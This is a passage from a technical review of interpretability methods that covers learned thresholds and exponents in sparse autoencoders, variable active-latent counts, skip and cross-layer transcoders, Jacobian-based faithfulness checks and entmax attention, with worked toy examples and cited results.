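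The formula also gives the value that a threshold should reach. If the decoder vector has length 1 and the latent's value equals the true strength of its concept, turning the latent off at the threshold adds θ² to the squared error. The slope is therefore zero when θ² = λ, or θ = √λ. With λ = 0.04, every such latent learns a threshold of 0.2, whatever its concept, so the threshold provides information only about the penalty. *AbsTopK* (2025) makes the related general point that choosing an SAE's activation function amounts to choosing a sparsity penalty.

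Differences from √λ are more informative. Suppose other concepts overlap with the latent's direction and inflate its value near the threshold by 0.1 on average. Turning the latent off then adds only θ² − 0.2·θ to the error, and the threshold rises from 0.2 to about 0.32. An unusually high threshold may therefore indicate interference between concepts. It may also reflect a difference in units, as with the rise in thresholds across the layers of Gemma 2 2B mentioned earlier.

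If no inputs are near the threshold, p(θ) is zero and the threshold doesn't move. For example, if a latent's value is always below 0.1 or above 0.5, every threshold in between gives the same output and the same loss. The threshold is then not identifiable, although the data determine when the latent should fire.

A gap like this may explain a result in *Sparse but Wrong*. JumpReLU SAEs trained on synthetic data with an average of 11 active features per input all had about 11 active latents, across a wide range of penalties. This is good evidence that the number reflects the data, because a number set by the penalty would have changed as the penalty did. The SAEs used a smoother penalty developed at Anthropic, so the √λ formula does not apply to them exactly.

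Thresholds can also fail to keep up with the rest of training. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) added random noise to the latents' values before thresholding and trained JumpReLU SAEs towards a target of 256 active latents. At the two highest noise levels, the SAEs had only 122 and 203 active latents, because the noise pushed values below the thresholds faster than training could lower the thresholds. At another noise level, the number of active latents was 30% above the target.

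### An exponent set by a schedule

Another way to reduce shrinkage is to change the shape of the penalty. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used the penalty

λ·Σ f^p

With p = 1 this is the L1 penalty. As p approaches 0, f^p approaches 1 for every active latent, so the penalty approaches L0.

Their method, p-annealing, keeps p at 1 for the first part of training and then lowers it steadily to 0.2. They start at 1 because penalties with a low p have more local minima, and training that began with a low p got stuck in their initial experiments. Whenever p changes, they multiply λ by the ratio of the old Σ f^p to the new one, measured on recent batches. Without this correction, the penalty was far too weak early in training, as one would expect if most activations were well below 1.

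They tested p-annealing on small language models trained on transcripts of chess and Othello games. For these models, a researcher can list properties that an SAE ought to find, such as a knight on a particular square. They scored each SAE by how well its best latent for each property predicted that property. SAEs trained with p-annealing did better than those trained with a constant L1 penalty and about as well as gated SAEs, which take more compute to train.

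This supports the claim that a penalty closer to a count gives better dictionaries. It doesn't show whether 0.2 is the right exponent for these models, because Karvonen and colleagues chose that value in advance. P-annealing is still in use. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) used it alone on a small model and found that about 73% of latents ever fired. When they also constrained each latent's encoder and decoder directions to agree, nearly all latents fired.

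### Why the penalty alone cannot determine p

Since the penalty is a smooth function of p, it may seem natural to train p by gradient descent along with the other parameters. The slope of the penalty with respect to p is

λ·Σ f^p·ln f

The logarithm is positive for activations above 1, which push p down, and negative for activations below 1, which push p up. For example, lowering p from 1 to 0.5 reduces the penalty on an activation of 2 from 2 to 1.41, but raises the penalty on an activation of 0.5 from 0.5 to 0.71.

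Whether a latent's activation is above 1 depends on the units. Fixing the length of the decoder vectors, or including it in the penalty, stops training from rescaling the latents freely, but the latents' activations still scale with the language model's activations.

To make p estimable, we can treat the penalty as part of a probability distribution. Suppose that positive activations have a probability density proportional to exp(−λ·f^p). The total probability must be 1, so we have to divide by

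∫ exp(−λ·f^p) df = Γ(1 + 1/p)·λ^(−1/p)

where the integral runs from zero to infinity and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The negative log-likelihood of one activation is then

λ·f^p + ln Γ(1 + 1/p) − (1/p)·ln λ

The first term is the original penalty. The other two come from the normalization and penalize distributions that spread their probability widely. At λ = 1 these two terms add up to 0 for p = 1, 0.69 for p = 0.5 and 4.79 for p = 0.2. A low p reduces the penalty on large activations, but now it lowers the total only if large activations are common enough to offset this added penalty.

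If we fit λ along with p, the units of the activations no longer affect the best p. Multiplying every activation by c and λ by c^(−p) leaves the first term unchanged and adds the same ln c to the total for every p. The table shows the effect for a large sample of activations from an exponential distribution, for which the correct p is 1.

| Average activation | Best p, penalty alone | Best p, full likelihood |
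|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 1 |
| 10 | the lowest value allowed | 1 |

The middle row is the most misleading. Its learned exponent of 0.46 reflects only the units, but it could be mistaken for a finding about how sparse the activations are.

The precedent for this approach is Jonathan Barron's *A General and Adaptive Robust Loss Function* (2019), which concerns prediction errors rather than activations. It defines a family of losses with a shape parameter α, where α = 2 gives squared error and lower values penalize large errors less. Lowering α never increases the loss on any error, so training on the loss alone would always push α to its minimum. Barron added a normalizing term, which makes the loss on small errors rise as α falls, so training lowers α only if large errors are common enough. He trained α this way in networks that generate images or estimate depth.

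Applying the same method to an SAE raises two further problems. First, most SAE activations are exactly zero, and a distribution with a sharp enough peak at zero fits the zeros arbitrarily well, so the best p falls towards 0 whatever the active values look like. Fitting p to the active values only avoids this. Second, the SAE produces the activations itself, so if λ and p train together with the encoder, the encoder can improve the likelihood without limit by shrinking all the activations while λ grows. Fitting p to a finished SAE is safer, although the result then describes activations that the training penalty has already shaped.

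### Letting the number of active latents vary

A TopK SAE uses the same number of latents, k, for a blank image as for a photo of a crowded street. Two recent designs let k depend on the input, and both papers interpret a high k as a sign of a complex input.

*AdaptiveK Sparse Autoencoders* (Yao and Du, 2025) builds this relationship in. Yao and Du had GPT-4.1-mini score the complexity of texts from 0 to 10, and trained a linear probe to predict the scores from another language model's activations. A fixed S-shaped function converts the predicted score into a value of k between 20 and 320. The probe and the SAE train together in the last phase, but the loss keeps the probe accurate and its weights close to their original values.

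Yao and Du report that k rises with text complexity and take this as support for their approach. But k would have risen even if complex texts did not need more latents. Their better evidence is that AdaptiveK reconstructed activations more accurately than seven other designs at equal sparsity. This suggests that the complexity score helps predict where extra latents are useful. A stronger test would be to assign the same values of k to inputs at random and check whether the advantage disappears.

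*SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) learns k without any complexity scores. A small network predicts k for each input, and a penalty applies when the average k exceeds a budget. The designer therefore sets roughly how many latents the SAE uses on average, and training determines how to distribute them across inputs. On image embeddings, the network predicted a low k for single objects on plain backgrounds and a high k for images with several objects or text.

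This result is more informative because the network received no information about which images were complex. But a test by Stępień and colleagues suggests that k also responds to other properties. Covering parts of complex images with black rectangles lowered k, but less than blurring the images or replacing the objects with background did. They suggest that the network partly treats the sharp edges of the rectangles as information.

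The size of the activations may matter too. A budget acts like a fixed penalty for each latent, and an input should get another latent whenever that latent reduces the squared error by more than the penalty. Suppose an input contains three concepts with perpendicular directions and strengths of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the penalty is 0.1. The latents would reduce the error by 1, 0.25 and 0.06, so the input should get only the first two. If all the strengths double, the reductions are 4, 1 and 0.25, and the input should get all three, although it contains the same concepts. Unless the designer normalizes the inputs, a high k may just mean large activations.

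Learning k did little to improve reconstruction. With a budget of 60 latents on the image embeddings, SoftSAE explained 86.5% of the variance, compared with 86.3% for TopK and 86.7% for BatchTopK. With a budget of 80 on Gemma 2 2B, it explained 87.4%, compared with 88.2% for TopK, though it used about 74 latents on average. If inputs differed greatly in how many latents they needed, we would expect a variable k to help more.

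The training method may have hidden some of the benefit. For most of training, SoftSAE gives every latent a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to k. Stępień and colleagues found that the SAE could store information in latents with tiny weights, which would make k too low. They therefore freeze the network that predicts k near the end of training and switch to keeping exactly k latents. This makes the final SAE sparse, but the network learned to predict k in the earlier phase.

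### When the budget is wrong

The number of active latents can only measure the number of concepts in an input if each latent represents one concept. This condition fails when the SAE is limited to too few active latents, because training then moves it away from the correct dictionary. In the synthetic data of *Sparse but Wrong* with 11 active features per input, an SAE limited to 5 active latents had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features under the same limit.

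For example, suppose two concepts have perpendicular directions and a strength of 1. Both are present on 60% of inputs, only the first on 20% and only the second on 20%. The SAE has two latents but can use only one at a time. If each latent represents one concept, the SAE misses a concept whenever both are present, so its average squared error is 0.6. If one latent instead represents the combination and the other represents the first concept, the only error is 0.5 on inputs with the second concept alone, which averages to 0.1 over all inputs. The second pair of latents gives much better reconstruction, but the SAE uses one latent whether the input contains one concept or two.

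In a simulation with five features, *Sparse but Wrong* started an SAE from the correct dictionary and allowed it an average of 1.8 active latents instead of the correct 2. When one feature tended to occur with each of the others, the latents for the others each absorbed some of it. When that feature tended to be absent if the others were present, they absorbed a negative amount of it. Allowing too many active latents also caused mixing, but many latents remained correct.

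The correct number of active latents is unknown for real language models, so the paper proposes an indirect measure. If each latent represents one concept, its decoder vector should have little overlap with most inputs, because most inputs do not contain that concept. In the synthetic data, this overlap was smallest when the SAE used the correct number. For BatchTopK SAEs in a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, it was smallest at about 200 to 250 active latents. Small groups of latents were also best at identifying known concepts at around that number.

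Stępień and colleagues studied the same layer with budgets of 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320, so most of their SAEs may have been in the range where latents mix concepts. The comparison is approximate because their dictionaries were half as large. There may also be no single correct budget, since *Sparse but Wrong* found signs that with 750 active latents, some latents had become cleaner while others mixed more concepts.

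### The assumptions behind each design

Even with a suitable budget, the number of active latents depends on the shape of the concepts. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show in *Projecting Assumptions* that each type of SAE suits a particular arrangement of concepts. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent responds on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from the others. TopK latents compete with each other, which gives them more flexible boundaries, but the fixed k suits data in which every concept has the same number of dimensions.

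One experiment used five clusters of points, each representing one concept, that varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK SAEs used the same number of latents for every cluster and explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more latents for higher-dimensional clusters.

This result supports letting k vary but weakens the interpretation of k as complexity. Every input in the experiment contained exactly one concept, yet some inputs needed many more latents than others. A high k can therefore mean that an input contains many concepts or one concept with many dimensions.

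Training cannot correct an assumption that every available setting shares. For example, a learned threshold can move a latent's boundary, but the boundary stays flat. In another experiment, some clusters could not be separated from the rest by a flat boundary. For these clusters, no ReLU or JumpReLU latent scored above about 0.5 at any sparsity tested, where 1 means that the latent fires on all of a cluster's points and no others. The best latents scored 1 on clusters that a flat boundary could separate.

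Hindupur and colleagues designed an alternative called SpaDE, which activates latents according to how close the input is to a set of learned points. It uses sparsemax, the α = 2 case of the attention family described earlier, so the number of active latents can vary. SpaDE scored 1 on both kinds of cluster, though it sometimes split one cluster between several groups of latents. In the experiment with five clusters, the number of active latents almost exactly matched each cluster's dimension, but only for one choice of training settings.

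## Skip connections and cross-layer outputs in transcoders

A plain transcoder has to rebuild an MLP's output from a few active latents, which write only to the layer they read from. A skip transcoder adds a direct linear path from the layer's input to its output, and a cross-layer transcoder lets each latent write to later layers as well. Both reduce to plain transcoders when the added weights are zero, so these weights are a choice parameter. Large values do not by themselves show that a layer of the language model is partly linear or that several layers build the same feature together.

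### A linear path beside the latents

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, introduced the skip transcoder, which computes

output = W₂·TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip·x + b₂

Here x is the MLP's input, W₁ and W₂ are the encoder and decoder, and TopK keeps the k largest latents. W₂ and W_skip start at zero and b₂ starts at the MLP's average output, so at first the transcoder gives the same output for every input. Training minimizes only squared error. The limit of k applies only to the latents, so the skip path can use all its weights on every input.

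Paulo and colleagues compared three kinds of dictionary on Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They measured how much the model's loss rose when each dictionary's output replaced the MLP's. To score the latents, they had a language model describe each one and then use the description to predict which passages (detection) or highlighted words (fuzzing) activate the latent.

| Dictionary | Active latents | Detection | Fuzzing | Rise in loss |
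|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 32 | 70.2% | 74.6% | 1.10% |
| Transcoder | 32 | 78.7% | 85.4% | 1.23% |
| Skip transcoder | 32 | 80.9% | 86.4% | 0.73% |
| SAE | 64 | 67.2% | 71.8% | 0.79% |
| Transcoder | 64 | 77.5% | 83.7% | 1.46% |
| Skip transcoder | 64 | 81.1% | 86.9% | 0.59% |

The skip path removed about 40% of the transcoder's rise in loss with 32 active latents and about 60% with 64, and interpretability scores rose slightly. The plain transcoder did worse with 64 active latents than with 32, which is odd and may mean one of the runs trained badly. For three other models, Paulo and colleagues report only SAEs and skip transcoders, so those results combine the benefits of the skip path and of predicting the output from the input.

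The claim that the skip path does not reduce interpretability applies only to the latents. The skip path is a matrix of about 590,000 numbers in Pythia 160M, and the interpretability scores do not cover it. Paulo and colleagues left its interpretation to future work. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) uses skip transcoders as its main design, partly because plain transcoders sometimes reconstruct less well than SAEs.

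### What a large skip term could mean

The skip path was added because a transcoder's rank is limited. Rank is the number of independent directions in which a linear map can change its output. As long as the same k latents stay active, a transcoder is a linear map of rank at most k. An MLP can also behave like a linear map over a small region, but usually one of much higher rank. A large skip term could therefore mean that the layer is partly linear, or that the latents cannot provide enough rank.

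It could also mean that the skip path is free. Suppose one unit of the layer computes ReLU(x), where x is a single number. A transcoder can copy it with a skip weight of 0 and a latent that fires when x is positive. It can also use a skip weight of 1 and a latent that fires when x is negative, because

ReLU(x) = x + ReLU(−x)

Both versions give the same output on every input, so reconstruction error can't determine the skip weight. The choice between them depends on the limit on active latents. If x is positive on 90% of inputs, the first version's latent must be active on 90% of inputs, and the second's on only 10%. Training should then favor a skip weight of 1, which reflects how often the unit is on.

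The skip term can also be large when every unit is on half the time. Suppose a layer applies ReLU separately to 1,000 independent inputs, each with a standard normal distribution, and the transcoder may use 32 latents. About 500 units are on at any time, far too many for the latents to copy. The best linear map multiplies each input by one half and explains 73% of the output's variance. The layer could be called partly linear because a linear map predicts its output fairly well, but it computes that output with 1,000 nonlinear units.

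The skip path also has a head start in training, as skip connections do in architecture search. Every input trains it from the first step, whereas the encoder gets no gradient until W₂ has moved away from zero.

Paulo and colleagues suggest comparing the skip term with a linear map fitted directly to the MLP. Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, fitted such maps to two families of language models, replaced one MLP at a time, and measured the rise in perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. Perplexity rose by at most 3.7% for any layer in GPT-2 Large, and by between 8.6% and 117.9% for the five layers tested in Pythia 160M. Pythia 160M, the model in which Paulo and colleagues isolated the effect of the skip path, is therefore far from linear, and near-linearity is a more plausible explanation for a large skip term in GPT-2 Large. But a small rise in perplexity may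 also mean that the layer contributes little, which could be tested by replacing its output with a constant.

Balogh also trained a small gate to choose between the MLP and the linear map for each token. In GPT-2 models, the gate sent 25 to 56% of tokens to the linear map, and perplexity rose by less than 1%. This share does not measure how often the layer is linear, because the training labels usually marked half of the tokens as suitable for the linear map, choosing those where the replacement did the least harm.

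Researchers could test the rank explanation by raising k and checking whether the skip path's benefit shrinks. The size of the skip term is a less useful measure because training doesn't push an unpenalized term to shrink, even when the latents could replace it. In Pythia 160M, the benefit grew from 0.50 to 0.87 percentage points as k doubled. This is evidence against the rank explanation, but it depends on the one plain transcoder that performed unexpectedly badly.

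In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only an MLP's most active neurons and trained a linear correction to their combined output. Adding a skip path further reduced the reconstruction error but did not bring the language model's predictions closer to the original model's. In Pythia 160M the skip path improved both, so its value seems to depend on what it is added to.

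### Comparing how the output responds to small changes

A replacement for a layer is mechanistically faithful if it computes the output in the same way as the original. Olah argues that faithfulness became a serious concern when researchers moved from SAEs, which describe activations, to transcoders, which describe a computation. Training one transcoder per layer limits the problem, because the transcoders must match the original model after every layer, but each one can still compute its layer's output in a different way.

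Olah used Jacobians to compare the absolute value network described earlier with the transcoder that memorized a repeated input p. A layer's Jacobian is a table of slopes showing how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. At p, where the first three coordinates are 1, the slopes for those coordinates are

| | Original network | Memorizing latent |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1, 0, 0 | λ, λ, λ |
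| Output 2 | 0, 1, 0 | λ, λ, λ |
| Output 3 | 0, 0, 1 | λ, λ, λ |

where λ depends on the latent's weights. The cosine similarity between the two tables is only 0.58, whatever the value of λ.

The loss term that removed the memorizing latent penalizes the squared difference between the Jacobians. Computing a full Jacobian for every input would be very expensive, since a model with vectors of length 2,560 has about 6.5 million slopes per layer. Olah's method instead multiplies both Jacobians by a random vector v and penalizes

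‖J_MLP·v − J_transcoder·v‖²

which is proportional, on average, to the full squared difference.

One weakness of this penalty is that a latent with large weights and a very negative offset can contribute steep slopes while barely activating, so training can match the Jacobian while incurring little L1 penalty. Olah also doubts that a perfect match is desirable. If a layer spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, its Jacobian has one strong direction for the active feature and nine weak ones that a good account should leave out.

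Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of transcoders for the Gemma 3 language models with those of the corresponding MLPs. In layer 22 of the 4-billion-parameter model, the cosine similarity was about 0.3. Nearly all of this came from latents whose encoder and decoder vectors closely matched those of a single MLP neuron. With only the other latents, the similarity was about 0.05.

The limit on rank makes part of the shortfall unavoidable. For example, if the MLP's Jacobian has 100 equally strong directions and 25 latents are active, the best possible cosine similarity is √(25/100), or 0.5. To see whether rank was the whole explanation, Shabalin and Piotrowski also scored the MLP's own most active neurons, using as many neurons as the transcoder had active latents. The neurons have the same limit on rank, but in late layers they scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders. Much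 of the difference must therefore come from which directions the latents use.

Some of those directions may be optimizer artifacts. In TopK transcoders, latents that matched no neuron stayed fairly close to their random starting directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48. In a JumpReLU transcoder with a similar starting scale, most of the latents still in use had moved much further.

Jacobians could also help to interpret a skip term. A linear layer has the same Jacobian on every input. To measure how close another layer comes to this, researchers could divide the squared norm of its average Jacobian by the average squared norm of its Jacobians. This ratio is 1 for a linear layer, one half for the layer of 1,000 ReLU units, and 0 for the absolute value network if positive and negative inputs are equally common. The ReLU layer's slopes therefore vary much more than one might expect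 given that a linear map explains 73% of the variance.

### Replacements with higher rank

If the latents lack rank, an alternative to the skip path is to give the sparse units themselves more rank. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, replace each latent with a small linear map that switches on for some inputs:

output = Σ φ(e·x − b)·U·V·x

Each map has its own direction e, offset b and matrices U and V, and φ sets the map's strength, which is zero on most inputs. A transcoder latent always writes in the same direction, but one of these maps can write in many directions, depending on x. The maps had ranks from 32 to 512, with more maps at the lower ranks.

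On a middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest of these mixtures reconstructed the output better than transcoders that had the same number of active units and were trained with 1,024 times as much compute. Matching the number of active units favours the mixture, because one active map of rank 512 can do far more than one active latent. Lindsey and colleagues could interpret when a map activates about as easily as when a latent does, but found it harder to interpret what the map does.

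They also compared Jacobians in a different, 18-layer model. The mixtures matched the MLP's Jacobian better than transcoders with the same number of active units did. As the dictionaries grew, the transcoders' match got worse, while the mixtures' match was more stable.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mixtures' advantage to their higher rank. Rank does not explain why larger transcoders did worse, since the limit on rank depends on the number of active latents, not on dictionary size. Memorization is a possible cause. In earlier work, transcoders represented addition with latents for individual facts, such as 6 + 9 ending in 5. A larger dictionary has room for more such latents, which can give the right output at a familiar input but the wrong slopes around it, as in Olah's toy model. The results are preliminary, and Lindsey and colleagues did not test this explanation.

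The Mixture of Decoders, which Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, developed independently, makes a similar change. It computes

output = (Cᵀa) ∗ (Dᵀz)

where z is an ordinary hidden layer with all its units available, a is a sparse list of coefficients, C and D are learned matrices, and ∗ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each active coefficient rescales the outputs of the shared matrix D. If none of these scale factors is zero, the resulting map has the same rank as D, and thousands of maps can share most of their parameters.

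Oldfield and colleagues trained sparse replacements for MLPs in four language models with up to 3 billion parameters. At every sparsity level, the Mixture of Decoders preserved the models' predictions better than skip transcoders, even though the skip transcoders had slightly more parameters. The skip connection, a single fixed linear path, therefore does not provide all the benefit available from higher rank.

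They also found that one map was active on most inputs and performed a common transformation, much as a skip path does. This supports the idea that the MLP does partly the same thing to many inputs. It does not show that the common part is linear in x, because the map acts on z, which the hidden layer computes with a nonlinear function.

The accuracy of this design is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because good predictions could come from copying the dense layer that researchers wanted to replace. That layer is one endpoint of the design, since the formula becomes an ordinary MLP of the original size when Cᵀa is the same for every input. But Oldfield and colleagues checked that single coefficients respond to recognizable topics and can steer the model's text, and found them competitive with transcoder latents on both.

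### One latent for several layers

A cross-layer transcoder gives each latent a decoder vector for its own layer and for every later one. If a_j is the list of activations of the latents that read from layer j, the predicted MLP output at layer l is

output of layer l ≈ Σ D_{j→l}·a_j, summed over j ≤ l

where D_{j→l} is the decoder from layer j to layer l. A model with 36 layers has 666 of these decoders. If training shrinks all the decoders to later layers to zero, 36 per-layer transcoders remain.

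Cross-layer transcoders are based on the hypothesis that several successive layers of a language model can work like one large MLP, each adding to the same feature without using what the others added. A cross-layer transcoder needs only one latent for such a feature, while per-layer transcoders need a separate one at each layer, so the circuits researchers trace are shorter with the cross-layer design. Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders to build their circuits.

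But layers can also work in sequence, with a later layer reading and transforming an earlier layer's result. A latent that writes directly to both layers hides this second step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a small network with known weights. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where the inputs are +1 or −1 and XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first layer computes

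e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, one of e and f is 1; otherwise both are 0. The same holds for g and h with c and d. The second layer computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

which is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 latents per layer. Under a strong enough sparsity penalty, no second-layer latents fired, and the first-layer latents reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly. Four of them acted as a lookup table, each firing on one of the four inputs that make the expression true. Per-layer transcoders also reconstructed the outputs perfectly, but their second-layer latents read e, f, g and h, as the real neuron does. Cutting the connection between the two layers breaks the original network, but the learned cross-layer circuit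 has no such connection.

### Why the shortcut is cheap

The usual penalty for cross-layer transcoders multiplies a latent's activation by the norm of its decoder vectors concatenated into one vector. If a latent has an activation of 1 and writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers, its penalty is √(1² + 1²) = √2, or about 1.41. Two separate latents that each write one of these vectors have a total penalty of 2. Over ten layers, the penalty is about 3.16 for a single latent and 10 for ten latents. A limit on the number of active latents favors the single latent even more strongly, because its extra decoder vectors don't count toward the limit.

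The joint norm avoided false differences in the earlier crosscoder example. But in a cross-layer transcoder, it favors using a single latent to represent the computation of several layers, even when the language model performs that computation in several steps.

The lookup table needs a latent for each combination of inputs. Four combinations are easy to memorize, but a language model may have far too many. The researchers acknowledge that such shortcuts may be infeasible in larger networks.

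One reader who objected to an early write-up wanted to see inputs on which the shortcut and the network give different answers. For example, a simple shortcut could add the four latents ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3), one for each choice of signs. This sum equals i on all 16 inputs. But if a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 1, the network computes e = 2 and i = 1, while the shortcut gives 0.

The researchers welcomed the suggestion but consider faithfulness a stronger requirement than agreement on new inputs. For example, repeated addition and the multiplication method taught in school always give the same answer by different steps. The reader replied that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. Both would consider a circuit wrong if it fails on new inputs, so they disagree only about circuits that pass such tests.

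Another reader pointed out that a single layer could compute this expression and asked whether the result still mattered. The researchers answered that the actual network uses two steps, which a cross-layer transcoder is supposed to reveal.

### Evidence from language models

If shortcuts are common in language models, a disproportionate share of the active latents should be in early layers. The researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 latents per layer and an average of about 12 to 15 active per layer. The first layer of the cross-layer version often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while the per-layer version had similar numbers in every layer. Because they trained the per-layer transcoders jointly and under otherwise matched conditions, the difference probably comes from the cross-layer decoders.

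They also traced circuits for several dozen prompts in Gemma 2 2B. Contributions to the predicted token built up steadily from layer to layer with per-layer transcoders, but nearly all came from the first two layers with a cross-layer transcoder. This comparison is less controlled because it used publicly available transcoders from different teams.

Neither result distinguishes a shortcut from the sharing that cross-layer transcoders are meant to capture. If many layers built the same features together, a single early latent could correctly replace several later ones, and activity would also move to the early layers.

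A case study of the MIT software licence gives more specific evidence. Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" after the licence's phrase "sublicense, and/or". In the per-layer transcoders, part of this prediction came from latents that respond to lists of present-tense verbs. These latents fired on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling", and had a similar effect in an invented licence. The researchers found no counterpart in the cross-layer transcoder, whose circuit suggested that the model had simply memorized the text.

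One reader thought this showed only that the cross-layer transcoder had missed a feature in one case. The researchers replied that the loss encourages such omissions and that they were working on more cases. They accept that the memorization account could be correct and that the intermediate step could be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders. Suppressing the verb latents changed the language model's own output, which is evidence that the model uses this step. But changing any direction that later layers read can alter the output, so the experiment does not settle how the model normally arrives at "sell".

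The researchers' preferred remedy, which they had not tried, was to penalize the sum of the separate layers' norms. This raises the penalty in the two-layer example from √2 to 2. Another researcher had used this penalty in cross-layer transcoders for Qwen 3 and reported little change in how active latents were distributed across layers. The decoder norms also varied more, which made the penalty harder to tune. This informal report suggests that the joint norm is not the main cause. But the penalty in that experiment used tanh, which levels off for large values, so a strongly active latent may have received about the same penalty whatever its norm. Using one latent instead of two would then still nearly halve the total penalty.

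Shabalin and Piotrowski examined the decoder norms in two public cross-layer transcoders, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each latent, they calculated the share of the total squared norm that belonged to later layers. The more a latent resembled a single MLP neuron, the lower this share tended to be, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 in the layers they examined. Latents that resembled no neuron generally had more than 80% of their squared norm in later layers. They see this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer outputs are unfaithful. However, a feature that several layers build together might not resemble any single neuron either.

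Accuracy does not resolve the question. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) compared the two designs in an image model and found that they performed very similarly as replacements for its MLPs. It then used the cross-layer version because its decoders show how much each layer contributes to later ones, but the same kind of values were misleading in the Boolean network.

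### Letting training divide the latents among layers

Training can also determine how many latents each layer uses. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) sets one budget of active latents for the whole model. For each token, it ranks the latents of all layers by activation times joint decoder norm and keeps the highest. The paper tests this method on Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, with a budget of 360 active latents per token. The main comparison is with a cross-layer transcoder that always uses 10 latents in each layer.

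The shared budget reduced the unexplained variance from 27.64% to 27.07%. A JumpReLU version did worse, leaving 32.17% unexplained with 452 active latents, but 41% of its latents had stopped firing. With the shared budget, most layers from 10 to 22 received 12 to 14 latents, and the last layer received 0.9. Between layers 5 and 27, the number of latents a layer received correlated at 0.85 with how poorly it was reconstructed under the fixed budget. This supports the view that the middle layers are harder to reconstruct.

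The pattern does not hold at either end of the model. Layer 3 received 13.8 latents although it was easy to reconstruct, and the last layers received few although about a quarter of their variance was unexplained under the fixed budget. Zhuo and colleagues connect this to how easily early layers can write to later ones. Their ranking also favors earlier layers, because a latent that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers scores twice as high as an equally active latent that writes one such vector, and latents in the last layer can write to only one. The last nine layers were also the only ones reconstructed less well under the shared budget than under the fixed one.

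The number of latents in a layer is therefore a poor measure of how much the language model computes there, because it reflects how much those latents reduce the total error, including the error in later layers. However, the shift towards early layers was milder in Qwen3 8B than in GPT-2 small, where the first layer dominated. In Qwen3 8B, both the shared budget and JumpReLU used the most latents in layer 16.

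Zhuo and colleagues also report more complete circuits, with the replacement score rising from 0.577 with the fixed budget to 0.617 with the shared one. This score is the share of influence on the predicted token that can be traced back to the input without passing through reconstruction errors. A higher score means the latents account for more of the prediction, but it does not show whether they follow the language model's own steps. In the Boolean network, the cross-layer transcoder had no reconstruction error, so its replacement score would have been 1 even though its circuit left out the second step.

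## Learned choices inside attention layers

The choice parameters in attention layers are trained together with the network under study, unlike those in SAEs and transcoders. They set how sharply a head concentrates its attention, how much it attends by position rather than by content, how much each of two attention mechanisms contributes, and how much of a head's output reaches the next layer.

### From softmax to sparsemax

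For scores z, the α-entmax function that Correia and colleagues used in their 2019 translation model chooses the attention weights p that maximize

Σ p_j·z_j + H_α(p), with H_α(p) = Σ (p_j − p_j^α) / (α(α − 1))

where the weights cannot be negative and must sum to 1. The first term favors tokens with high scores. The second is a form of entropy, which favors spreading the weight. As α approaches 1, it becomes the ordinary Shannon entropy, whose slope is infinite at a weight of zero, so every token gets some weight. For α above 1 the slope at zero is finite, and a token with a low enough score gets no weight at all. Each head had its own α, equal to 1 + sigmoid(a) for a trainable number a, which kept it between softmax at 1 and sparsemax at 2.

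The exponents started at random values, and most of them fell at first, towards softmax. After about a thousand steps, some changed direction. One encoder head dropped to about 1.3 and then rose to nearly 2, which made it one of the sparsest in the model. The starting values therefore did not determine the result, unlike in the first Infini-attention run, where they largely did. Correia and colleagues suggest that spread-out attention is more useful while the model is still uncertain. But the attention scores also changed during training, and the exponents may have moved partly to compensate.

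By the end of training, the encoder's exponents had split into the sparse and denser groups mentioned earlier. The exponents in the decoder, which writes the translation, formed only one group for each of its two kinds of attention. Correia and colleagues speculate that because decoder heads can see only the words written so far, they would lose too much information by ignoring many tokens.

The learned choices do not by themselves show that the encoder contains focused heads and diffuse heads, because a head can also become more focused by enlarging its scores. For two tokens whose scores differ by s, sparsemax gives the higher-scoring token a weight of (1 + s)/2, up to a maximum of 1, and softmax gives it 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Sparsemax with a gap of 0.5 and softmax with a gap of 1.10 therefore both produce the weights 0.75 and 0.25. The table compares a sparsemax head with a softmax head whose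 scores are 2.2 times as large.

| Gap in the sparsemax head | Higher token's weight, sparsemax | Higher token's weight, softmax |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.99 |

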